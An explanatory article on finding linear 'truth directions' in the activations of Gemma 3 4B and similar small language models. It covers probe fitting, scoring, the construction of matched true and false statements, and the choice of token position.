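# Probing for truth directions in Gemma 3 4B and other small multimodal language models

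## The model, its residual stream and the idea of a truth direction

A truth direction is a line in a language model's internal activation space along which true and false statements separate. A researcher looks for one by running the model on sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", recording its activations (the numbers it computes while processing each sentence), and searching for a weighted sum of them that is higher for the true sentences than for the false ones. If the same weights also separate true from false sentences not used in the search, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, and the researcher can measure it without asking the model anything.

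Researchers want such a readout because what models write is unreliable. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, pointed out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Measuring the model's internal state would offer a check that does not depend on its answers. Researchers still dispute how far this is possible and what such a measurement captures. Some study small open models such as Gemma 3 4B, which Google DeepMind released in March 2025. It has about four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), takes both text and images as input, and runs on one machine.

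### From text to the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, single digits or punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries for Gemma 3. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in Gemma 3 4B is a list of 2,560 numbers. At this point the vector depends only on the token, so "bank" has the same vector in every sentence.

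A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave an account of this process that interpretability researchers now commonly use. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token position to another. The other part, a small feedforward network usually called the MLP, works on each position by itself. Both take the current vector as input and add their output to it, so that at any one position

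$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$$

where $h_0$ is the token's own vector, $a_{\ell}$ is what attention adds at layer $\ell$ and $m_{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities of the next token. Gemma 3 also rescales the vectors that enter and leave each part, which does not disturb the additive picture.

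Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A signal that appears in a middle layer may therefore still be readable several layers later. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour, so none of the 2,560 coordinates has a special status. That is a good reason to look for directions, which mix many coordinates, and to be wary of claims about a "truth neuron".

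Token position also matters because attention over text runs only backwards. In "Paris is in Japan", the vector at "Paris" cannot depend on the word "Japan". Only vectors at the last word or later can reflect the whole claim. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took their readings at the sentence's final punctuation mark.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position for one input. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so each token has 35 activations, counting the initial embedding. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, a study of how this model handles contradictions and paradoxes, Lee (2026) stored those 35 vectors at a single position for each of 85 prompts. That makes 85 × 35 × 2,560 numbers, or about 15 megabytes at 16-bit precision, which is small enough for an e-mail attachment.

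### Probes, directions and how to score them

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and compares it with a threshold:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \text{label "true" if } s(h) > 0$$

The weights $w$ form a vector in the same space as the activations, and $w \cdot h$ measures (up to scale) how far an activation lies along it. For example, in two dimensions instead of 2,560, let $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. A true statement with activation (5, 5) projects to 7 and a false one with activation (5, 0) projects to 3, so a threshold at 5 ($b = -5$) separates them. A truth direction is a $w$ along which true statements tend to project further than false ones. The simplest way to get one is to take the difference of means, which is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

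With 2,560 weights and only 85 sentences, some $w$ will almost always separate the sentences under any labelling, even a random one. Only scores on sentences held out from the fitting therefore count as evidence. Two scores are common in the literature.

AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the two classes but in the wrong order. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so if a probe's scores all drift upwards on a new topic, its AUC can stay perfect while its accuracy at the old threshold falls to chance.

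Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracies within each class. If a classifier labels one true statement and three false ones all as false, its ordinary accuracy is 75%, even though it has learned nothing. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on the false statements and 0% on the true one, which is no better than chance. When Lee sorted the model's own answers into "coherent" and "not coherent", ordinary accuracy was 82.4% but balanced accuracy was only 67%, because four fifths of the prompts were incoherent and the model rejected nearly everything.

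### Gemma 3 4B

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) describes four models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The 4B model has 3.2 billion parameters in its transformer layers, 675 million in its table of token vectors and 417 million in its image encoder. Its weights take up 8 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. In five of every six attention layers, a token can attend only to roughly the last thousand tokens, while the sixth layer covers the full context of 128,000. This difference hardly matters for a test sentence of a dozen words, because every layer can cover the whole sentence.

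Images enter through a separate network, a version of the SigLIP encoder, which the team kept frozen while training the language model. The encoder takes a picture of 896 by 896 pixels, and its output is always condensed to 256 vectors, called soft tokens. According to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a projector module produces these soft tokens, which attend to one another in both directions, whereas text tokens attend only to what came before. From the first layer on, pictures and words share one residual stream of the same width, so a researcher can apply a direction fitted on text, unchanged, to a prompt that contains a picture. The encoder never receives the sentence, so any comparison between picture and sentence must happen in the language layers.

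The model comes in two versions. The base version was trained to predict the next token over 4 trillion tokens, with a larger model's probabilities as its target. The instruction-tuned version (the "IT" in "Gemma 3 4B IT") then went through a second round of learning from a larger model, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness, mathematics, coding and other skills. Its input uses a chat format with markers around each turn, so the last token before the answer is a marker rather than part of the statement. The two versions also have different weights and hence different activations, so results from one may not hold for the other.

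Gemma 3 4B has limited factual knowledge. Its instruction-tuned version scored 4.0 out of 100 on SimpleQA, a test of short and mostly obscure factual questions, and the 27B version scored only 10.0. A probe cannot recover a statement's truth value if the model has no information about it, so test statements for a model this size have to stay close to well-known facts.

Gemma 4 has since succeeded Gemma 3. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes the nearest model in size, E4B, which has 4.5 billion "effective" parameters out of 8 billion in total, takes audio as well as images, and can write out its reasoning before it answers. With that reasoning mode on, E4B scores 69.4 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, compared with 43.6 for Gemma 3 4B in the earlier report. Some of the changes are directly relevant to probing. E4B has an additional set of token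 vectors for each layer, so information about which token is present enters throughout the stack, not just at the bottom. The 12B model has no image encoder and instead projects raw patches of pixels into the stream. A direction found in Gemma 3, or even the best layer to read, may therefore not carry over to Gemma 4.

Google publishes the weights of both Gemma 3 and the newer model, so anyone can run either on one machine and record every activation (Lee used a single Apple M5 Max). Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text. One reason to stay with the older Gemma 3 is that it also has Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders.

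A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent an activation with a few features from a large learned set. Its encoder turns the activation's 2,560 numbers into, say, 16,384 non-negative feature values, nearly all zero. Its decoder approximately rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero feature.

Training a full set of these autoencoders takes a lot of computation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained them for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. For the 4B model, the choice is widest at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, where the residual-stream autoencoders have from about 16,000 to a million features. For most purposes, the developers recommend a medium size with 30 to 60 features active at a time, according to Google's download page for the instruction-tuned set, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*.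 Each feature has its own direction, so a researcher with a candidate truth direction can check which features point the same way and what other sentences activate them. The layer numbers are easy to misread because McDougall and colleagues count the first transformer layer as 0. In a 35-row table that begins with the embedding as row 0, the output of their layer 12 is in row 13.

### Where the idea came from

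The papers that shaped later research on truth directions appeared between December 2022 and the end of 2023. Burns and colleagues relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, a property few features other than truth share. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-no question, makes one copy answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two copies confident probabilities adding up to one, without using the correct answers. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, it reached 71.2% accuracy, a modest gain over the 67.2% of the models' own calibrated answers. A probe fitted with the correct labels reached 83.7%. A test with misleading prompts gave a more striking result. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the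 probe's accuracy did not fall. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fitted a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for one model of about 7 billion parameters and 83% for another. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so strictly speaking it did not identify a direction.

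Marks and Tegmark returned to linear probes, using deliberately plain sentences ("The city of [city] is in [country]") and LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes fitted on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English word translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, and the simple difference of means did about as well as more elaborate fits. The 7-billion model did worse, and its activations for the number comparisons clustered by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. Marks and Tegmark concluded that a general representation of truth emerges with scale. Gemma 3 4B has fewer parameters than the smallest model they tested, so it may lack one. But parameter counts compare poorly across generations, so this has to be measured on Gemma 3 4B itself. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* rates the instruction-tuned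 4B model as competitive with the 27B model of the previous generation.

### Three questions to keep apart

A good AUC or balanced accuracy on held-out statements shows that a probe can predict from the activations whether a statement is true. As Lee stresses, this result does not show that the probe's direction is the concept named by the label or that the model uses that direction.

Showing that the probe detects truth, rather than something correlated with truth in the test set, takes different evidence. In Marks and Tegmark's city sentences, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text, so a detector of probable text would have scored well. Across the negated sentences, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the model's most probable continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.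 Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark concede that, even with such controls, simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

To test whether a model uses the direction a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. Marks and Tegmark fitted two directions on the same city sentences, one by difference of means and one by logistic regression, and the two classified a set of translation statements about equally well. They then added each direction to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations while it classified false statements from that set. The difference-of-means direction closed 77% of the gap between the model's answers to false statements and its answers to true ones, while the logistic regression direction closed only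 13%. A direction fitted on non-factual text that contrasted only likely and unlikely last words closed 70%, although it detected truth poorly across the other datasets. This may be because truth and probability nearly coincide in the translation statements, but it still means that a direction can change a model's answers about truth without being a truth direction.

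## Writing the true and false statements

A probe uses any difference between the true and false sentences that helps it tell them apart, not only truth. If the false sentences tend to be longer or to mention more obscure places, the probe can score well by tracking length or obscurity, and this can't be detected from the score alone. Much of the work of finding a truth direction is therefore in writing the sentences.

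### Minimal pairs and loose lists

The quickest way to get a test set is to collect true and false sentences separately, or to use a benchmark built that way. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how well surface features alone distinguish true from false statements in such sets. They first tested TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark on common misconceptions, whose current version pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. They fitted a simple classifier to six features of each answer, including the number of negation words, the rate of hedging and the word count, without using the question or a language model. It separated correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. The number of negation words mattered most, and leaving it out lowered the AUC to 0.641. That makes sense, since the right response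 to a misconception is often a denial. The six features gave a much higher AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and made-up answers, where the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

A leaky set can be pruned. The procedure of Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removes the question whose two answers contribute most to the pattern, refits the classifier, and stops once the AUC falls to a chosen limit. It then restores any questions that keep the AUC within that limit. On TruthfulQA this removed 40% of the data, leaving 476 questions and an AUC of 0.528. The pruning only targets the six features the researchers chose to measure.

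Writing minimal pairs avoids much of the problem. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, defines a minimal pair as two sentences with the same subject and template that differ in exactly one content word, so that one is true and the other false: "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is a sum of contributions from the subject, the template, the last word and the truth of the whole. Subtracting the false sentence from the true one then gives

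$$h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}} \approx (\text{effect of truth}) + (\text{effect of "star" rather than "planet"})$$

The subject, the template, the topic and most of the style have cancelled out, but the swapped word remains and needs to be handled separately.

Vicidomini gives three reasons not to make true statements false by inserting "not", although that would be easier. Negation has its own direction in the activations, so the difference between "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" mixes truth with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). The extra word also shifts every later token by one position, so the two sentences no longer line up. Finally, negated sentences are more useful as a second set of pairs, in which both the true and the false statement contain "not".

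### Matching the two groups

Here is a small invented set with four sentences of each kind.

| True | False |
|---|---|
| Whales are mammals. | Sharks are mammals. |
| Bats are mammals. | Eagles are reptiles. |
| Dogs are mammals. | Frogs are birds. |
| Salmon are fish. | Bees are reptiles. |

The rule "true if the sentence contains 'mammals'" classifies six of the eight statements correctly, and "true if it contains 'mammals' or 'fish'" classifies seven correctly. Neither rule requires knowledge of animals. A probe with 2,560 weights could easily find such a rule, because activations carry plenty of information about which words are present.

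The cure is to let two subjects trade endings.

| True | False |
|---|---|
| Whales are mammals. | Salmon are mammals. |
| Salmon are fish. | Whales are fish. |

Every word now occurs equally often in both columns. If a classifier scores a sentence by adding up a fixed number for each word, its total over the true column equals its total over the false column, so it cannot score both true sentences above both false ones. Its AUC on these four sentences is exactly 0.5, whatever the numbers are. To do better, a classifier has to use the pairing of subject and ending.

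Marks and Tegmark used a looser version of this in their city sentences. They drew each false country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true sentences, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also left out cities that share a name with another city on their list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted words with more than one good translation from the translation set by hand. For sentences that join two city claims with "and", they made each claim true independently with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 71%, so that the joint claim is true half the time.

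In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested whether wording alone could separate the true sentences from the false ones by fitting classifiers to short runs of letters and words, without a language model. Chance on these sets is about 50%. The classifiers scored 46% on the city sentences and 45% on their negations, so the true and false sentences in those sets were well matched in wording. They scored 62% on a set of loosely collected common claims and 65% on the Spanish translations, although the Spanish estimate is rough (95% interval: 52% to 76%). On the two sets of number comparisons, they scored 99% and 97%. The numbers there run only from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a sentence beginning "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn the order of the numbers from the labels.

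A probe that is fitted and tested on number comparisons therefore shows very little. Fitting on numbers and testing on something else can still be informative. When Garg fitted the wording classifier on the number sets and tested it on the translations, it scored 49%, while the published probes scored 97% on the same transfer. Garg calls the score available from wording the floor, and suggests reporting how much of the remaining room a probe fills:

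$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With a floor of 0.65, a ceiling of 1 and a probe at 0.90, $U$ is about 0.71. The floor takes minutes to compute and needs no activations, so there is little reason not to compute it before probing a new set.

The true and false statements should also match in topic and length. If the true sentences were about geography and the false ones about medicine, the probe would learn to detect medicine instead of falsehood. Length should be counted in tokens rather than words, since a rare name may take up four or five tokens. The swapped word should also have the same role in every sentence. If it is the subject in the false sentences and the last word in the true ones, a probe can separate them by that difference instead of by truth. Plain wording also helps. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*,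 probed ten models, including Gemma 3 4B, and found that true and false statements became harder to separate as typos, unusual word order or translation made the text less like ordinary English.

### The final full stop

Researchers usually read the activation at a sentence's last token, so it matters what that token is. Vicidomini ran the same measurements on six models, with and without a full stop at the end of each sentence.

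When every sentence ends with a full stop, the last token has the same vector at the embedding layer each time, so every score ties and the AUC is exactly 0.500. If the AUC rises in later layers, attention must have carried information from earlier words to the full stop. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer word, "star" in one sentence and "planet" in the other. The vectors then differ already at the embedding layer, where the AUC averaged 0.534, with a range of 0.480 to 0.549. This departure from chance is small, but the model has not yet computed anything about truth at that layer, so it is no longer a clean baseline.

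The other effect is more serious, because a researcher who left off the full stops could have concluded that truth is one-dimensional in every model. Vicidomini compares a full linear probe, which can use all the coordinates, with a single axis, the main direction along which the members of each pair differ. With full stops, the full probe's AUC was higher by 0.094 on average, which suggests that one direction misses part of the information about truth. Without them, the gap shrank to 0.016. It was zero in one model, and in another the single axis did slightly better.

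Vicidomini's explanation is that the measurement without full stops mostly picks up the identity of the answer word, which occupies a single direction in embedding space. This is plausible, but the comparison does not rule out that the truth signal is also more concentrated at the answer word. Marks and Tegmark saw something similar in LLaMA-2. When they read the last word instead of the punctuation, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true.

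Every sentence needs a full stop that the tokenizer keeps as a separate token. Some datasets leave out the full stop. CounterFact, a large collection of factual sentences that probing studies often reuse, was built for another purpose and does not specify what follows the answer, so Vicidomini had to add the full stop, as did Marks and Tegmark.

### What the model knows

The labels in a test set are based on what people know. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a small model may have learned almost nothing about Bissau. If so, fitting a probe on the sentence only adds noise. This is a practical concern with Gemma 3 4B because its factual knowledge is limited.

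The usual way to check whether a model knows a fact is to give it the start of the true sentence and see whether it supplies the right ending. Vicidomini uses the term "know-rate" for the share of facts that pass. The model generates up to eight tokens, choosing the most probable one each time. The fact counts as known if the generated text begins with the right answer or contains it after a space, ignoring capitalization. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed on 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts, a know-rate of 32%.

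Vicidomini treats the know-rate as a lower bound, since a model may have learned a fact and still continue the sentence another way. After "Snow is", for example, "falling" is as natural as "cold". But the rule can also overcount, because a completion that mentions the right answer only to deny it would pass. For open-ended beginnings, a researcher can instead compare the model's probabilities for the true and false endings. This check is easier to run, but a model is more likely to pass it by luck.

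Probes seem to work much better on facts the model has learned. On 45 hand-picked pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete, the single axis reached an AUC of 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. On 250 CounterFact pairs, the AUCs were 0.792 and 0.854. Some of that drop may occur because CounterFact covers many more kinds of fact. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the single axis fell to 0.638 while the full probe still reached 0.841, so a single axis works poorly on mixed material.

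Even if the model passes the check, a probe may fail on some wordings of a fact. Haller and colleagues repeated their experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using only questions it had answered correctly, and true and false statements still became harder to separate as the wording became less ordinary. The check should therefore use the same wording as the test sentences and the same version of the model, base or instruction-tuned.

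### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

Dropping unknown facts makes for a cleaner set, but it leaves open what a probe does when it meets one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third answer. In their account a statement is true for a model if the model's stored knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if it supports neither one. They criticise three assumptions behind earlier probes:

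- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** A probe built this way has to treat every statement it does not find true as false, even if the model has no information about it.
- **Human labels stand in for the model's knowledge.** The Bissau sentence is their example. They add that a raw probe score is not a degree of belief: a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad.
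- **The information sits at the last token.** It may appear earlier, when the claim is completed, and fade before the full stop.

To test this they wrote three datasets, with affirmative and negated versions of each kind of statement.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
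| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The "neither" statements are about things that do not exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated the names with a program that learns which short runs of letters follow one another in real names, then removed any that turned out to exist. Of 500 invented cities, 310 were missing from a geographical database, and a web search found no match for 219 of those. They assigned each subject and its ending to only one of the training, calibration and test groups, so a statement and its negation were always in the same group.

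The definition is about what the model has learned rather than the logic of the sentence, so it does not class "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as false, though one could call it false because there is no such city. The definition assumes that invented names are a fair substitute for real facts the model never learned, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say needs further validation.

Their probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), takes in the activations of all the tokens in a statement. It is based on the support vector machine, or SVM, a linear classifier that keeps the boundary between two groups as far as possible from both. Training a detector of true statements takes three stages:

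1. The method treats each statement as a bag of tokens. A true statement must contain at least one token that carries the "true" signal, and the other statements must contain none. If one token in a bag of $n$ has the value +1 and the rest have −1, their average is $(2-n)/n$, or −0.75 for eight tokens. The first SVM requires the average score of each true statement to reach at least that level, apart from a penalty for exceptions.
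2. It scores every token in the true statements with this first SVM. A token keeps the label "true" only if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
3. It discards the bags and fits an ordinary SVM to the relabelled tokens.

Two more detectors, for "false" and "neither", work the same way, and a final step combines the three into probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses held-out examples to turn these probabilities into a set of plausible labels that includes the right one at least 90% of the time on average. If the set contains exactly one label, the probe gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains.

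Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on sixteen open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B but not Gemma 3. The difference-of-means probe often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false, even though conformal prediction allowed it to abstain. Asking the models directly also worked poorly, because they tended to give one answer too often. sAwMIL outperformed a three-class SVM fitted to the last token in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

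These comparisons favor sAwMIL less than they seem to. It trained on hundreds of "neither" examples, while the difference-of-means probe had none. The 46 wins come from a test in which the SVM scored every token in the sentence after training only on last tokens. When the SVM scored only the last token, it did about as well as sAwMIL, though sAwMIL generalized better to the other datasets. Reading at the answer word also brings back the problem Vicidomini found there, so balancing the answer words matters even more with this method.

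They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They cut off each statement before its ending ("The city of Riga is in"), added a probe's direction to the activation at that point, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the right ending than that of a random one. In standardised units, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.155 for difference of means. A method that fits truth and polarity separately had an effect of 0.411, although it classified the statements less well than sAwMIL.

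Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites. Their evidence is the effective rank of the "true" and "false" directions, which would be near 1 if the directions lay on one line and reaches 2 if they are fully independent. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the SVM. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each detector separates one class from the other two combined. Suppose that in two dimensions true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. The difference of means is (1.5, −1.5) between true statements and the rest, and (−1.5, −1.5) between false statements and the rest. These directions are at right angles, so a distinct third group is enough to produce a high effective rank. The evidence is better that sentences about invented things look different inside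 the model, though the difference might come only from the presence of an unfamiliar name.

### Familiar fiction and invented names

One way to examine that possibility is to use familiar statements that have no real-world truth. Dies, Maynard and colleagues, including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, did this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026). They added sentences such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is correct within a well-known cartoon, and compared them with invented sentences such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". One set of invented names copied the letter-pair frequencies of the real names and another copied those of the fictional names, so spelling was less likely to explain any difference.

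They then asked 21 models whether a true statement was true, false or neither, with 100 sentences of one kind placed before the question, and counted how often a model stopped accepting a statement it had accepted without those sentences. On the city statements, the median model stopped accepting 51% or 53% after invented sentences, depending on the set of names. After fictional sentences it stopped accepting 27%, or 17% if all the sentences were correct within their fiction. On word definitions, the figures were 49% and 67% for the two sets of invented sentences, 34% for fictional sentences, and 29% for fictional sentences that were all correct within their fiction.

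The corresponding experiment with probes had much smaller effects. Dies and colleagues relabelled one group of fictional or invented statements as true, refitted sAwMIL and measured the share of true statements that it no longer classified as true. This share stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. The two experiments are not really equivalent, because in the probe experiment the model never reads the 100 sentences and only the labels change. But the probe results suggest that true statements are fairly easy to tell apart from unfamiliar ones, even when some of the unfamiliar ones are labelled as true.

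Dies and colleagues also ranked the kinds of statement by the probability the models gave to their key words, as a rough measure of familiarity. True statements ranked highest on average, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. Familiarity is therefore correlated with truth even among statements about real things, and a set of only affirmative sentences cannot separate the two. Fictional statements also need their own category, because labelling them true makes the meaning of that label less clear, and labelling them false trains a probe to count some familiar claims as false.

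### A worked set

The following set puts these precautions together. Its 20 topics come in ten couples that trade endings.

| First topic | Second topic |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Tokyo is in Japan. |
| The Sun is a star. | Mars is a planet. |
| A salmon is a fish. | An eagle is a bird. |
| Iron is a metal. | Helium is a gas. |
| A carrot is a vegetable. | An apple is a fruit. |
| Snow is cold. | Fire is hot. |
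| Grass is green. | Blood is red. |
| Hamlet is by Shakespeare. | Don Quixote is by Cervantes. |
| The capital of Italy is Rome. | The capital of Spain is Madrid. |
| Christmas is in December. | Halloween is in October. |

Each topic appears in four forms, following the design Vicidomini uses to study polarity.

| Form | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | Paris is in France. | The plain fact, which the model should be able to complete |
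| Affirmative, false | Paris is in Japan. | The minimal pair of the first form, with only the ending changed |
| Negated, true | Paris is not in Japan. | A true sentence whose key words do not belong together, so a detector of familiar combinations gets it wrong |
| Negated, false | Paris is not in France. | A false sentence whose key words do belong together; it also stops "not" from signalling truth |

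This makes 80 sentences, half of them true. Each ending, such as "France", occurs in two true and two false sentences, and "not" occurs in 20 true and 20 false ones. The familiar combination of Paris and France occurs in one true and one false sentence, so familiarity no longer correlates with truth across the set.

All eight sentences from a couple form one statement family and have to stay on the same side of any split, because they share their words. Splitting a family can lower a test score as well as raise it. Garg showed that a wording classifier fitted on the city sentences and tested on their negations scored 35%, well below chance, because it had memorised city-country pairs whose labels were now reversed.

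Ten families are enough to try out a method and catch mistakes in it, but too few to support a firm claim about Gemma 3 4B, however many sentences they contain. That would need many more pairs, each checked against what the model can answer correctly. Sentences about invented cities should be left out of the fitting and used as a separate test of whether the probe confidently classifies them as true or false.

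## Reading the activations and fitting a direction

After preparing the statements, a researcher runs each one through the model, saves the activations and looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The token, prompt format and number format used when saving the activations can change the direction as much as the fitting method does.

### From a sentence to a table

The procedure is the same for almost every study of this kind:

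1. Put the statement into the exact text the model will receive, including the token that marks the start of the input and any chat markers.
2. Tokenize the text and find the position of the token to read.
3. Run the model once over the whole text, with the option to return its internal states switched on, before it generates anything.
4. At that position, keep the 2,560 numbers from the embedding and from each of the 34 layers.
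5. Save them as one row of a table of prompts by layers by width, with a parallel list of each prompt's label, form and statement family.

The 80 sentences of the worked set give a table of 80 × 35 × 2,560, or about 7.2 million, numbers. Lee saved the model's written answers in a separate file so the activations could later be compared with either the correct labels or those answers.

The easiest mistake is to read the wrong token. Programs often process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones, so the last position may hold padding instead of a word. If every sentence should be read at its full stop, the embedding row of the table must be identical for all of them, and any difference means the position is wrong. In Hugging Face Transformers, the library Lee used, the last of the 35 vectors has already passed through the model's final rescaling, unlike the others, so its size cannot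 be compared with theirs.

### Which token to read

The main options are to read the activations at the last token of the statement, read them at the last token of the prompt before the answer, or average them over several tokens.

Marks and Tegmark chose where to read the activations by running a swapping experiment on LLaMA-2. The prompt gave two labelled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", making the statement true. They saved the activations from the Toronto prompt, then ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, each time overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The swap had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the end of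 the prompt already contained the answer, since feeding them straight into the model's output step produced words like "true". Marks and Tegmark therefore read the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet computed the output word. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the full stop carried this information for city sentences but not for translations, so the right position can depend on the kind of statement.

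Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, whose sAwMIL method searches all the tokens for the signal, also report that probes trained on last tokens give confident predictions at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence contains a claim. A direction fitted at the full stop is therefore poorly suited to tracking truth word by word.

Reading the last token of the prompt makes sense if the prompt asks for a judgement, but it measures something different from reading the end of a bare statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on bare statements and on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost at right angles in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Punctuation was not the cause, because replacing the final colon with a full stop made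 little difference in the layers where truth became readable. Probes fitted under differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another. Being asked to judge a statement seems to change how the model represents it, or to add a representation of the coming answer. When the model answers wrongly, a probe on the prompt's last token may track the answer instead of the truth.

Averaging activations across tokens works well on long texts. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained linear probes to detect answers that made claims their source documents did not support. Across four models, probes had an AUC of 0.733 to 0.803 when activations were averaged over the whole answer, and 0.632 to 0.703 when they were taken from the second-to-last token. An unsupported claim can occur anywhere in an answer, so a probe that reads only one position can easily miss it.

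A minimal pair is a different case. The tokens before the swapped word are the same in both sentences, and attention runs only backwards, so their activations are identical and cancel. If the sentences have $n$ tokens and only the answer word and the full stop differ, the difference between their averages is

$$\bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\Delta_{\text{answer}} + \Delta_{\text{stop}}\right)$$

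where each $\Delta$ is the difference at that token. The average therefore brings back the identity of the answer word, which reading the full stop was meant to keep out. Its signal also shrinks as the sentence gets longer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met a large-scale version of this problem when they built probes for requests to help with cyberattacks, because a short harmful passage in a long input hardly moved the average. Their remedy was to take the highest-scoring token instead. For statements of a dozen words the full stop is the better default.

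### The chat format and the start token

After a statement such as "Paris is in France.", the chat format of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 adds a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the model's turn, the word "model" and another line break. Code that takes the last position reads the activation at this final line break. That position can attend to the whole statement, but it is also where the model predicts the first token of its reply. To read the activation at the end of the statement, a researcher has to find the position of the full stop.

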